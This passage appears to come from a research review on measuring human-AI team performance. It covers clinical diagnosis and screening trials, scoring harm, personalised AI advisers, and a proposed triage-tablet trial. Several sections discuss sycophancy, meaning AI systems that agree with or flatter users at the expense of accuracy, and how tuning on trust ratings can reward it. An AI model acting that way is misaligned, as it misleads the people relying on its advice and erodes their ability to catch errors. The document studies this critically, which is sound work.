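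An earlier trial simply gave physicians access to GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that they scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The later trial's structured comparison may have helped people use the AI's advice, although the model and the cases may account for some of the difference between the two trials' results.

The ALLIANCE trial of 2026 found no gain in diagnostic accuracy when physicians used an AI. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases with or without Prof. Valmed, a language model certified in Europe for medical use. The control group could use any resource except language models. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with the AI and 35.0% without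 it.

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Tool to Teammate*, AI first | 75% | 85% | 90% | +10 | −5 |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, AI second | 75% | 82% | 90% | +7 | −8 |
| GPT-4 trial | 74% | 76% | 92% | +2 | −16 |
| ALLIANCE | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | −2 | −2 |

Small differences in the table could be due to chance. In *From Tool to Teammate*, for example, neither group scored significantly below the AI alone.

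In ALLIANCE, about two thirds of the participants who used the system called it trustworthy, and more than 80% said they would use it again. Their average confidence in their diagnoses rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the control group improved by about as much with ordinary resources. A hospital that collected only the ratings would have had no reason to suspect that the AI added nothing to accuracy. However, the study used only three difficult cases, which are too few to judge the system in general.

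Synergy sometimes occurs in medicine. In a randomised trial, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (*Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, 2025) found that students with a language model were more accurate than students with conventional resources and than the model alone. They also took longer, averaging 505 seconds per case instead of 287.

The largest of these studies to score treatment plans, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), suggests why synergy is often missing. Its test uses real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The 2026 version adds a randomised study of 101 physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Physicians wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI, but those who used it still scored below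 leading models working alone.

Physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced better scores than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 achieved, so each had something useful to add to the other's plan. The calculation may slightly overstate the benefit, since a longer plan has more chances to include what the specialists wanted, although harmful recommendations did lower the score.

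In all these trials, "AI alone" is a slightly misleading name. The AI received a written case after somebody had already talked to the patient, examined them and decided what to write down. A score of 90% on such cases doesn't show that an AI would get 90% without a doctor. These trials therefore compare two ways of handling the last step of a diagnosis, and probably understate what the doctor contributes to the whole process.

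### A trial that followed patients

The MASAI trial in Sweden scored decisions and also followed 105,934 women after breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

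Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), compared rates of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's preset standard for showing that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse.

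This is strong evidence of augmentation, and the human-only baseline was demanding because it used two radiologists rather than one. The trial had no group where the AI read mammograms alone, so it can't show synergy.

The trial also shows how much the apparent benefit of AI depends on which outcome is measured. Per 100,000 women, the AI group had about 140 more cancers found at screening but only about 21 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have caught some of the other extra cancers, and finding those earlier may save lives. Others may never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so it can't show how many cancers were of each kind.

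### Choosing what to score

A simple count of errors gives a forgotten follow-up call the same weight as a missed haemorrhage. Wu and colleagues gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Whether a pair achieves synergy can depend on weights like these. In an invented example, a medic with a tablet makes 12 mild errors, while the tablet alone makes two mild errors and one severe one. The pair makes more errors than the tablet alone, 12 against 3, but causes less weighted harm, 12 against 26.

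Wu and colleagues chose their weights because the ranking of AI models stayed stable when the weights were varied slightly. This is a sensible statistical reason, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Researchers should ask clinicians and patients about the weights before seeing any results, then report whether other reasonable weights would change the conclusion.

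The score should also count failures to act, because if it counted only harmful actions, doing nothing would get a perfect score. In the same test, doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems.

Even with an agreed list of errors, the result depends on who checks for them. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of an AI assistant in Nairobi clinics, physicians who reviewed the records found 12.7% fewer treatment errors with the assistant. Two AI models that reviewed them found 21.5% and 19.1% fewer. The physicians agreed on whether a record contained an error only slightly more often than chance would predict. Careless or inconsistent reviewing tends to hide real differences, so the true benefit may be larger than 12.7%. But AI reviewers may be biased towards records that another AI helped to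 write.

Speed is harder to fit into a single score. In ALLIANCE, physicians took 94 seconds per case with the AI and 206 without it. At those rates and accuracies, a physician would make about 13 right and 26 wrong diagnoses in an hour with the AI, or 6 right and 11 wrong without it (an original calculation that ignores breaks and fatigue). Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to patients who are not seen. After an explosion, a casualty whom no one examines may die, so faster work at the same accuracy is clearly valuable. Doubling the number of wrong diagnoses is harder to justify in an outpatient clinic, where patients can wait until the next day.

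Rare disasters barely affect an average. If a trial of 600 independent decisions contains no catastrophic error, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200, using the usual 95% upper limit of 3 divided by the number of decisions. Researchers can add cases designed to provoke a disaster and report them separately. They should also report results separately for different groups of patients. Suppose a human-AI pair raises accuracy from 90% to 94% for 900 patients but lowers it from 90% to 80% for another 100. Overall accuracy rises to 92.6%, even though the smaller group is worse off.

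Finally, using an AI may change how well a person performs without it. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine at their clinics and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so something else may have caused the drop. If using AI did weaken the doctors' skills, they would be less able to find adenomas whenever the system fails.

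Loss of skill can also make augmentation look better than it is. Suppose a doctor scores 40 alone and 55 with an AI, a gain of 15. If her unaided score falls to 34 after a year of using the AI, and she still scores 55 with it, the measured gain rises to 21 even though the pair performs no better. Researchers who follow a team over time should therefore compare its score with both the person's original unaided score and her current one.

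### When a person has to decide

Some people object that synergy is the wrong test in medicine and war. If the law or professional ethics requires a person to decide, a hospital can't use the AI alone, however well it scores. It can only choose whether the doctor works with the AI, so the test should be augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation can be the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

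The objection is correct about what a hospital should buy. A tool that raises doctors' accuracy from 75% to 85% is worth having even if the AI alone would reach 90%. But researchers should still test the AI alone, because its score helps explain a disappointing result. If the pair scores 76% and the AI alone scores 92%, the hospital should work on how doctors use the advice, but if the AI alone scores 33%, the hospital needs a better AI. Legislators can also use the comparison to see how much a rule requiring human decisions reduces accuracy, and weigh that against accountability and the other reasons for the rule.

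In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) make a broader criticism of how researchers use complementarity, which others call synergy. They argue that researchers should treat it as one piece of evidence that a person and an AI form a reliable team, rather than as the gold standard. A reliable team is one whose decisions are usually good enough for the job. In their view, this reliability justifies a patient or regulator in accepting the team's decision.

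A team can be reliable without synergy, because nobody can improve on an AI that is always right. Synergy also doesn't guarantee reliability. A person who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time might reach 50% together, which is synergy, but no patient should rely on a team that is wrong half the time. Ferrario and colleagues add that researchers can calculate synergy only after they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about the patient in front of her. A yes-or-no test for synergy also doesn't measure how large the gain is or how much time and effort it takes.

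They would therefore also look at whether the team performs well across groups of patients and after software updates, whether the task and data meet the standards of the field, and whether the institution trains its staff and investigates errors. This describes what a regulator needs to know better than any single score does. However, they don't say how much each kind of evidence should count, which they think depends on the setting. An institution could therefore excuse a poor result by pointing to its training programme and audits. Good procedures are a reason to expect a team to keep performing well, but only if someone has first measured its performance.

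## Personalised AI partners: effects on trust and on performance

A personalised triage tablet would learn how one medic works and adjust to her. Developers hope this will improve triage, and it might. But people tend to like systems that agree with them, so medics could give a personalised tablet higher trust ratings even if it didn't improve triage.

### What a system can adapt

| What the tablet adapts | How this could improve results | How it could only please |
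|---|---|---|
| Goals and values | The medic spends less time overruling advice based on priorities she rejects | The tablet repeats her priorities even when they are bad ones |
| When and how advice appears | She has to answer first if she tends to accept advice without checking it | The tablet hides advice that annoys her but that she needs |
| Communication style | She gets short answers that she can take in under pressure | The tablet flatters her or copies her manner |
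| Who handles which cases | Each partner takes the cases it judges better | She keeps the cases she enjoys |

Dividing the cases is the most direct way to achieve synergy. Suppose bleeding and airway cases are equally common, and a tablet is right about 80% of each. One medic is right about 90% of airway cases and 70% of bleeding cases, and her colleague's scores are the reverse. If the tablet always takes the bleeding cases, the first medic's team gets 85% right, but her colleague's gets only 75%, worse than either partner alone. If each medic instead takes the type of case they are better at and the tablet takes the other, both teams get 85% right.

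It is hard to find out who is good at what. If the first medic got 18 of 20 airway cases and 14 of 20 bleeding cases right, chance could easily explain the gap.

People differ in how they use advice, which is a reason to adapt it to each person. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers to sort statements about food into facts and myths, and let them choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer and explanation. People who tend to leave decisions to others asked for its answer more often, spent less time reading its explanations and said they relied on it more. People who tend to research their decisions thoroughly spent longer on the explanations. The experiment did not test whether adapting the advice to these habits would help.

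### Learning how a player values health and time

DARPA's In the Moment programme matched AI systems to people's values in cases with no agreed right answer, so it could not score joint performance. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, used a task they could score. In two experiments, 54 students each controlled a soldier who searched 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, a drone reported the probability of a threat. The student could send in an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds, or send the soldier in at once and lose 5 points of health if a gunman was inside. A recommender system with extra information about the sites advised the student whether to use the robot.

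Players had to finish quickly and stay healthy, and they could decide for themselves how much each goal mattered. The system represented a player's priorities with a weight w for health and 1 − w for time. It started with a probability for each possible value of w and updated these after every choice, using Bayes' rule:

new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × probability of the player's choice if w is correct

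To calculate the last term, Bhat and colleagues assumed that a player simply follows the advice with a probability equal to her trust, t. Otherwise she makes her own choice, which is more likely to be the action that better serves her priorities. If q is the probability that her own choice would match the advice, then:

probability of following the advice = t + (1 − t)q

probability of refusing it = (1 − t)(1 − q)

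Suppose every player is either cautious or hurried, and the system starts by treating the two as equally likely. It advises entering without the robot, which a cautious player would choose on her own 10% of the time and a hurried one 80%. Trust is 0.5. If the player refuses, the probability that she is cautious rises from 50% to 82%. If she follows the advice, it falls only to 38%. Following the advice is weaker evidence of her priorities, since she may have done it only because she trusts the system.

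Each player completed three missions, one with each of these strategies, in varying order:

- The non-learner gave advice based on fixed weights and treated the player's weights as identical to its own.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the player's weights to predict her trust and behaviour, but still gave advice based on its own fixed weights.
- The adaptive learner estimated the player's weights and based its advice on them.

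In the experiment with 30 students, the system started with a good estimate of what players wanted, based on earlier players from the same university, who mostly put health first. In the experiment with 24 students, it had no such estimate and started by treating every weighting of health against time as equally likely. Bhat and colleagues measured trust with a version of Muir's questionnaire. They scored performance by combining the percentages of health and time left, weighted by the importance each player had given them before the mission.

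| Average result | No prior knowledge: non-learner | No prior knowledge: adaptive | Good prior: non-learner | Good prior: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muir trust score (0–100) | 34.5 | 60.6 | 74.2 | 68.3 |
| Choices matching the advice (of 40) | 28.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on it (1–7) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 31.1 | 36.9 | 39.0 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 55.8 |

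When the system had no prior knowledge, adapting to players greatly increased their trust and reduced their workload. Players were also less frustrated and believed they had performed better, but their measured performance did not differ significantly between strategies. The non-adaptive learner scored 35.0 on trust, close to the non-learner, and 49.1 on performance, between the other two strategies.

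*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), by the same four researchers, explains that these 24 players usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they behaved similarly whatever the advice. If so, the adaptive learner had mostly learned to recommend what players were going to do anyway, and the rise in agreement from 28 to 36 choices doesn't mean it had more influence. Such recommendations could still be useful, because the lower workload would leave a soldier more attention for other things.

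When the system started with a good estimate, adapting to players brought no significant benefit, and players were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive learner's advice less predictable.

Trust was also higher in the non-learner with a good prior (74.2) than in the adaptive learner without one (60.6). The scores came from different students, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a sensible default may provide most of the benefit of personalisation. In simulations for *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, the fixed system weighted health and time equally, so it recommended risks that cautious players did not want. If the fixed system in the 24-person experiment did the same, much of the 26-point increase in trust came from replacing a poor default.

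The simulations also suggest that perfectly matching values may not be ideal. When both the player and the system were extremely cautious, trust was generally low. The system recommended the armoured robot because of the expected danger, but the player judged each recommendation by its outcome, so on a quiet mission the robot often seemed a waste of time.

### What the 24-person result allows

Without prior knowledge, the adaptive learner's average performance was 5.7 points higher than the non-learner's. How uncertain this gain is depends on how closely each player's two scores were related, which Bhat and colleagues do not report. If the correlation was .5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 13 points, and the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting only a true gain of about 10 points or more. (The calculations in this part of the section are original and use the published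 averages and standard deviations.)

The correlation of .5 is an assumption. The other experiment's published test result implies an average correlation of about .6 between a player's performance scores. With a correlation of .6, the interval for the 24-person experiment would be about −1 to 12, and the smallest reliably detectable gain would be about 9 points.

These are large effects for this task. For a player who cared only about time, 10 points would mean finishing two and a half minutes sooner, the time it takes to deploy the armoured robot ten times. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit that a real search team would want. Bhat and colleagues say the adaptive learner maintained "the same objective team performance", but the data don't show that performance improved or that it stayed the same.

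With a good prior, the adaptive learner scored 5.6 points lower than the non-learner. If we again assume a correlation of .5, the interval is about −13 to 2. The evidence for this loss is therefore almost as strong as the evidence for the 5.7-point gain.

The scoring also favours personalisation, because it uses each player's own priorities. A commander who needed the town searched quickly would score the same missions differently, and might prefer a system that urged cautious soldiers to hurry.

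### The conflict between agreeing and correcting

A tablet that always agrees with the medic cannot correct her mistakes, but if it often disagrees, she may stop trusting it and ignore it when she needs help. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models this conflict mathematically.

In their model, people ignore the AI when their confidence is above a certain threshold. When they are less sure, they accept its advice with probability r, which equals the share of their confident cases in which the AI agrees with them. Their accuracy in the unsure cases is therefore:

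accuracy when unsure = r × AI's accuracy + (1 − r) × person's accuracy

Suppose a medic sorts 100 casualties. She is confident about 50 and gets 45 of them right. She is unsure about the other 50 and would get 25 right on her own. The table compares three hypothetical tablets.

| Tablet | Agrees with her when she is confident | Is right when she is unsure | Casualties she sorts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
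| Aligned | 95% | 50% | 70 |
| Complementary | 60% | 90% | 82 |
| Adaptive | 95% | 90% | 89 |

The medic would get 70 cases right without a tablet, so she trusts the aligned tablet but it does not help her. The complementary tablet is much better at the hard cases, but she rejects 40% of its advice on them because it contradicted her on cases she felt sure about.

Amin and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a single AI model can't be best at both agreeing with a person and correcting them. As the model nears maximum agreement, each further increase in agreement reduces its accuracy more on the cases where the person needs help. They therefore propose an ensemble of two models, one that learns to predict the person's answers, mainly in cases where people are confident, and another that learns to give correct answers, mainly where people are unsure. The system can't observe the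 user's confidence directly, so for each case it shows the answer of whichever model is more confident. In their analysis, the guaranteed benefit is largest when confident and unsure cases are equally common and the two models differ greatly.

The researchers tested the ensemble on artificial college admissions data and on photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds. They simulated people's decisions rather than having people use the system, and based the simulated mistakes and confidence levels on 4,644 earlier human answers to the photographs. The simulated people represented typical human performance, so the test did not involve learning about individual users.

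| AI | AI alone | Simulated person with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for teamwork | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Adaptive ensemble | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The simulated person alone was right 65.1% of the time, so the aligned AI made the results worse, while the ensemble improved them by 10 points (augmentation). However, the team with the ensemble still scored 7.5 points below the 82.6% that the ensemble would have scored alone, a synergy of −7.5 points. The ensemble was also much more accurate than the standard AI, partly because Amin and colleagues deliberately stopped training the individual models at about human accuracy. Some of the team's improvement may therefore come from having a better AI. A fairer comparison would use a standard AI that was also right 82.6% of the time.

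A bigger concern is that the ensemble often agrees with people who are confident but wrong. In the triage example, the medic makes five confident mistakes, and the adaptive tablet would agree with many of them. This does no harm in the model, which is built on the assumption that she would never have listened to the tablet in those cases. But Jones and colleagues found that many students gave up right answers they were highly confident about after talking to an AI, so confident people do sometimes listen. A medic who is sure that a casualty can wait might take a second look if the tablet showed "now". An ensemble that agrees with her to keep her trust would remove that chance to catch the mistake and would reassure her instead.

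### Agreement, warmth and flattery

Researchers can vary how much an AI agrees with people while using the same underlying model. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in Britain talk with a version of GPT-5 for a few minutes about a controversial topic, such as spending on space exploration. The researchers randomly assigned the model a side to argue and an extroverted or introverted personality to adopt.

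People rated the assistant as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. When agreement was one standard deviation higher, trust and competence ratings were each about 0.2 standard deviations higher. These effects are small, but they came from one brief conversation, and the trust measure was the S-TIAS, a validated questionnaire. Someone who saw only these ratings might conclude that the more agreeable assistant was a better product.

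The assistants that people rated most persuasive changed their opinions least. People moved further towards assistants that disagreed with them. Part of this may be a statistical effect, since people who first give a strong opinion tend to give a milder one when asked again, which would look like movement towards an opposing assistant. The experiment could not measure this effect because it had no group that answered twice without a conversation. Even so, the ratings were a poor guide to how much an assistant had changed people's opinions.

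Matching personality did not have the same effect on trust as matching opinions. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted assistant about equally, and introverts trusted the introverted one less than extroverts did. An assistant that copies a medic's manner may therefore not even please her.

Warmth and personal references also had less effect on trust than one might expect. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether an invented city should approve an expert-recommended budget for the risks of a flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. It gave everyone the same arguments, but some people got a warm version with greetings, praise and emojis, some got explanations that referred to their own job or hobbies, some got both, and some got neither.

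Neither warmth nor personal references significantly affected trust. The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts most. Warmth and personal references each weakened this effect by about 7 points out of 100 when used alone, but an assistant that combined them was about as persuasive as the plain one. Among people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between versions. The task had no right answer, so these changes of mind don't show whether anyone decided better.

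The two experiments probably had different results because they personalised different things. Eder and colleagues' assistant could share the user's opinion, while Yazan and colleagues' assistant never agreed with the user and only changed how it presented its case. Together, the experiments are better evidence that agreement raises ratings than that a friendly tone does. Researchers should therefore say exactly what they personalised, since "a personalised assistant" could describe either system.

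Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Eder and colleagues cite research that traces it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This rewards the model for agreeing with people's stated opinions even when those opinions are wrong. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues which found that training language models to sound warmer could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Warmth didn't raise trust in Yazan and colleagues' own experiment, but training a model to be warm may still make its advice worse.

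A hospital could create the same problem by using a medic's trust ratings to tune her tablet. If she rates it higher on days when it agrees with her, the tuning will favour agreement whether or not she is right. Her ratings would then rise as the tablet became less able to correct her, and nobody would notice from the ratings alone.

### Adapting the help to the person

The most encouraging evidence comes from studies that adapt when and how an AI helps, then score people's decisions. One reason to adapt the help is that some useful forms of it are slow. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews evidence that people tend to overrely on an AI when they see its recommendation with an explanation, apparently because they don't think hard about either. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making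 under Time Pressure* (2023) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people answer before they saw the advice reduced overreliance. But a medic with ten casualties has little time for extra steps, so it would be better to impose them only on people who need them.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tested a way to identify people who over-rely on AI. Participants played a doctor who had 20 minutes to treat as many sick aliens as possible, and each alien was a logic puzzle. The AI's advice appeared before the participant's first answer, after it or not at all. The researchers included "probe questions" with deliberately wrong advice to see who would follow it. After two well-chosen probes, they could predict with over 90% accuracy whether someone would be in the more overreliant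 half of participants, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a second experiment, they used the probes to choose how to help each person. For example, when the AI was uncertain, people who tended to overrely did not see its recommendation. Other people still saw it, because they could check a wrong answer and sometimes use it to find the right one faster. Overreliant people were more accurate with the personalised approach than with the other approaches tested, while everyone else did about equally well with all of them. On average, people responded at least as fast with the personalised approach.

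This is a good model for personalisation because it uses people's behaviour, improves decisions and helps those who need it most. It also withholds advice that overreliant people would have been happy to follow, so it may not raise their trust ratings. However, the study used puzzles. A hospital could not give a medic deliberately wrong advice about a real casualty, so it would have to use probes in simulated exercises. Swaroop and colleagues think that overreliance depends on the task and even the day, so a medic who passes two probes in a quiet classroom might still accept too much advice during a night shift.

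Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built Modiste, a system that learns which form of help works best for each person. It starts with no information about the user. Its more successful version uses similar cases the person has already handled to estimate how often they make mistakes with each kind of help. It usually chooses the kind with the fewest mistakes, but sometimes tries others to learn more. Modiste needs feedback on whether each answer was right, which is easy to get in a quiz but much harder in triage, where the outcome may take days to emerge.

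In the first of two experiments, 30 people identified animals in 100 pictures, either alone, with an AI's prediction or with other people's answers. By the last ten pictures, people using this version of Modiste made fewer errors than those given any fixed kind of help or a generic system based on earlier users. The differences were statistically significant, but each group had only five people, and the task strongly favoured Modiste. Bhatt and colleagues had altered the pictures so that the AI was more helpful for deer and cats, and other people's answers were more helpful for horses and frogs. This pattern was the same for everybody, so Modiste may have succeeded mainly by learning which help suited each animal. A well-trained generic system could also learn this.

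The other experiment was closer to normal use. Fifty people answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, and the help available was an early language model's answer to each question. People with Modiste did better than people working alone, but no better on average than people who always saw the model's answer. Most participants generally benefited from the answers, which left little room for personalisation. Modiste did learn to withhold them from some people who were good at mathematics, the one subject in which the model was weak. Such cases should become rarer as models improve, although a tablet would still need to identify the medics who can spot its remaining errors.

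Trust ratings can also help such systems decide when to intervene. *Adjust for Trust* tested this with science questions and medical diagnoses. When a person's trust was low, the assistant gave reasons to support its answer, which improved accuracy. When trust was high, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced overreliance. A developer who wanted the highest possible trust score would not use the second intervention, because it is meant to make the assistant less convincing. The results support using trust ratings to decide what help to give, as long as researchers judge the help by the decisions people then make.

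### A game partner that steers the team

Some AI partners adapt to people's play to improve it rather than match it. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, built one for Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare and serve soup together. They trained many simulated teams to cooperate in different ways. They then trained a model to recognise which of these teams the current players resembled, and rewarded the AI partner for moving the team towards the patterns that scored best.

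Thirty people tested it in three kitchens. Ten each played with an AI partner, and the other 20 played in pairs with an AI as the third player. Everyone also played with two other AI partners, which researchers had trained to cope with many styles of play. Players couldn't speak, so they had to work out their partners' intentions from how they moved.

In the two-player version of a kitchen where ingredients had to pass along a chain, teams scored 251 points with the new partner and 217 and 174 with the others. In a three-player kitchen where players depended heavily on one another, the corresponding scores were 479, 435 and 423. Of the 12 comparisons across all kitchens and team sizes, these four showed significant differences. That is more than one would expect by chance, but ten teams per comparison were too few to establish whether the other eight differences were small or zero.

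Sheng and Paleja also asked players about trust, satisfaction, how smoothly the team worked and how fairly it shared the work. Players generally rated the new partner favourably compared with the other two AIs, but they trusted human teammates more. The paper reports no statistical tests of these ratings. Players rated each partner only after finishing all three kitchens with it, so the ratings can't show whether they noticed where the new AI had helped them. Every team included an AI, so the scores can't show whether people would have done better with another person in its place.

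## A study that could show personalisation improves joint performance

Experiments on personalised systems have mostly tested students or online volunteers on games and puzzles, and some compared the personalised version with a poor generic one. A trial with working medics could show more clearly whether personalisation improves joint performance. The trial below is an original design, and its numbers are invented or calculated from stated assumptions.

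### Stating the claim

The claim that personalisation improves human-AI teamwork is testable only if it specifies the users, cases, comparison and outcome. Otherwise, almost any favourable result would support it. One testable version is that, in simulated mass-casualty exercises, army medics who use a triage tablet with a model personalised to them cause less harm per 100 casualties than medics who use a generic version of the same model.

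Researchers score harm by counting 9 points for each missed emergency and 1 point for each urgent place given to a casualty who didn't need it, after asking clinicians and patients whether those weights are reasonable. A casualty whom the medic doesn't reach within half an hour counts as "later", so a tablet that slows her down will score worse.

Both versions use the same model to assess casualties. The personalised version also learns which injuries a medic tends to misjudge and how readily she accepts advice, then adjusts when it gives advice and in how much detail. If it also had a newer model, a better result might be due to that model rather than to personalisation.

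Testing the model by itself would not settle the question either. In an example from *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems* (Singh, 2025) about detecting improvised explosive devices, changing only how the human fitted into the system changed the results significantly, even though the technology performed the same.

### What to compare

Researchers call each condition in a trial an arm. This one has five.

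| Arm | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Medic alone | Medics would do just as well without a tablet |
| Tablet alone | The tablet would do just as well without a medic |
| Generic tablet | Any tablet with this model would help as much |
| Sham-personalised tablet | The gain comes from believing the tablet is personal, or from replacing a poor default |
| Personalised tablet | None: this is the arm the claim is about |

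The sham-personalised tablet has settings fitted to another medic, chosen at random, but the researchers describe it as fitted to its user. The medics will probably believe this. In one experiment in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, participants were told that two systems were adaptive and judged them to be so, though neither was. The paper recommends placebo controls for this reason. Telling medics not to expect much would be a poor substitute for such a control, because *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* found that people expected AI to help them however the experimenters described it.

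The personalised tablet has to beat both the generic one and the sham. Suppose harm is 36 points with the personalised tablet, 36 with the generic one and 45 with the sham. The personalised tablet beats the sham by 9 points, but only because settings fitted to the wrong person increase harm. If harm is instead 30 points with both the personalised tablet and the sham, and 36 with the generic one, anybody's settings work better than the default, and the developer should change the default instead of personalising.

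Comparing the medic using the personalised tablet with the medic alone tests for augmentation, and comparing that pairing with the better of the medic alone and the tablet alone tests for synergy. The tablet-alone arm needs no participants, so there is little reason to leave it out. If money is short, the medic-alone arm is the first to drop. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, note that early studies can often take the unaided standard from existing data. Without the medic-alone arm, the trial could still compare the two tablets, but it would give weaker evidence that either is better than no tablet.

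A team that can't include the sham arm could describe the generic tablet as personal too. That would equalise expectations but would not reveal a poor default. Either version involves deception, so the researchers should tell medics at enrolment that some descriptions may be inaccurate and explain everything afterwards. They should use the sham only with simulated casualties.

### Choosing the casualties

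The main score should come from a realistic mix of injuries and the tablet's real advice. Suppose the tablet is wrong about 10% of casualties but misses an emergency in only 2%. A medic who triages 80 casualties will see fewer than two of these dangerous mistakes on average, so the researchers add four casualties for whom they change a correct "now" to "later". With 150 medics in each group, this adds 600 encounters with dangerous advice per group.

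These planted errors should resemble mistakes the model has made in earlier tests, because absurd recommendations would only test whether medics can spot obvious errors. The researchers should also vary when the errors occur, so that medics don't learn to expect one per exercise.

Planted errors need a separate score, because the number researchers plant could determine which tablet gives better overall results. In this invented example, medics with the personalised tablet get 4% of casualties wrong when its advice is right and 60% wrong when its advice is wrong. With the generic tablet, the figures are 7% and 40%. If 10% of the advice is wrong, medics make fewer errors overall with the personalised tablet (9.6% against 10.3%). If 20% is wrong, they make more (15.2% against 13.6%).

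The trial also needs casualties that expose each medic's bad habits. For example, one medic may tend to classify quiet casualties as "later", even when they are bleeding internally. A tablet personalised to gain her approval will show the same classification, while one personalised to improve her decisions will make its warning harder to miss. All medics see the same casualties, which cover various common habits. Before the scored exercises, the researchers use each medic's practice results to list which casualties test her habits.

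None of the casualties used to fit the tablet should appear in the scored exercises, or the tablet might do well by reproducing data it was fitted to. The scored exercises should also include new kinds of incident, such as a train crash if the practice sessions were all about explosions. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that results may not apply to new conditions if test data are too similar to training data, but that the model may fail without the testers learning much if the data are too different. The guidebook adds that good measures of how well data match real operations are generally lacking, so experts will have to judge the match.

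Some casualties should be difficult for the tablet as well as the medic. The National Academies found little research or guidance on testing human-AI teams at the limits of what the AI can do, where a medic most needs to know when to take over.

### When there is no agreed answer

The harm score works only when researchers know who needed urgent care. For other cases, they could ask a panel of experts, use what later happened to real patients, or ask the medic what she thinks on reflection.

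The experts should see only what the medic could have known, and they should not know which tablet she used. They don't have to agree. If seven out of ten would choose "now", that choice can score 0.7 and "later" 0.3. This scoring reasonably penalises a medic for an eccentric reading of the injuries, but it also penalises her for unusual priorities that may be defensible.

Later outcomes are more objective. Researchers can build exercises from real patients' records and check who needed surgery or a transfusion within hours. But a record shows only what happened after the treatment the patient received. If doctors treated a man at once and he recovered, that doesn't show he could have waited. Luck also affects outcomes. A sensible decision to hold back the last units of blood will look bad if the expected second group of casualties never arrives.

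The medic's own considered judgement is the most relevant standard when the disagreement is about values and every option is lawful. To get it, researchers show her the case again some weeks after the exercise, with no time limit and no reminder of her choice or the tablet's advice. The tablet may have changed her priorities. Researchers can check for this by collecting her judgements on similar cases before she first uses it.

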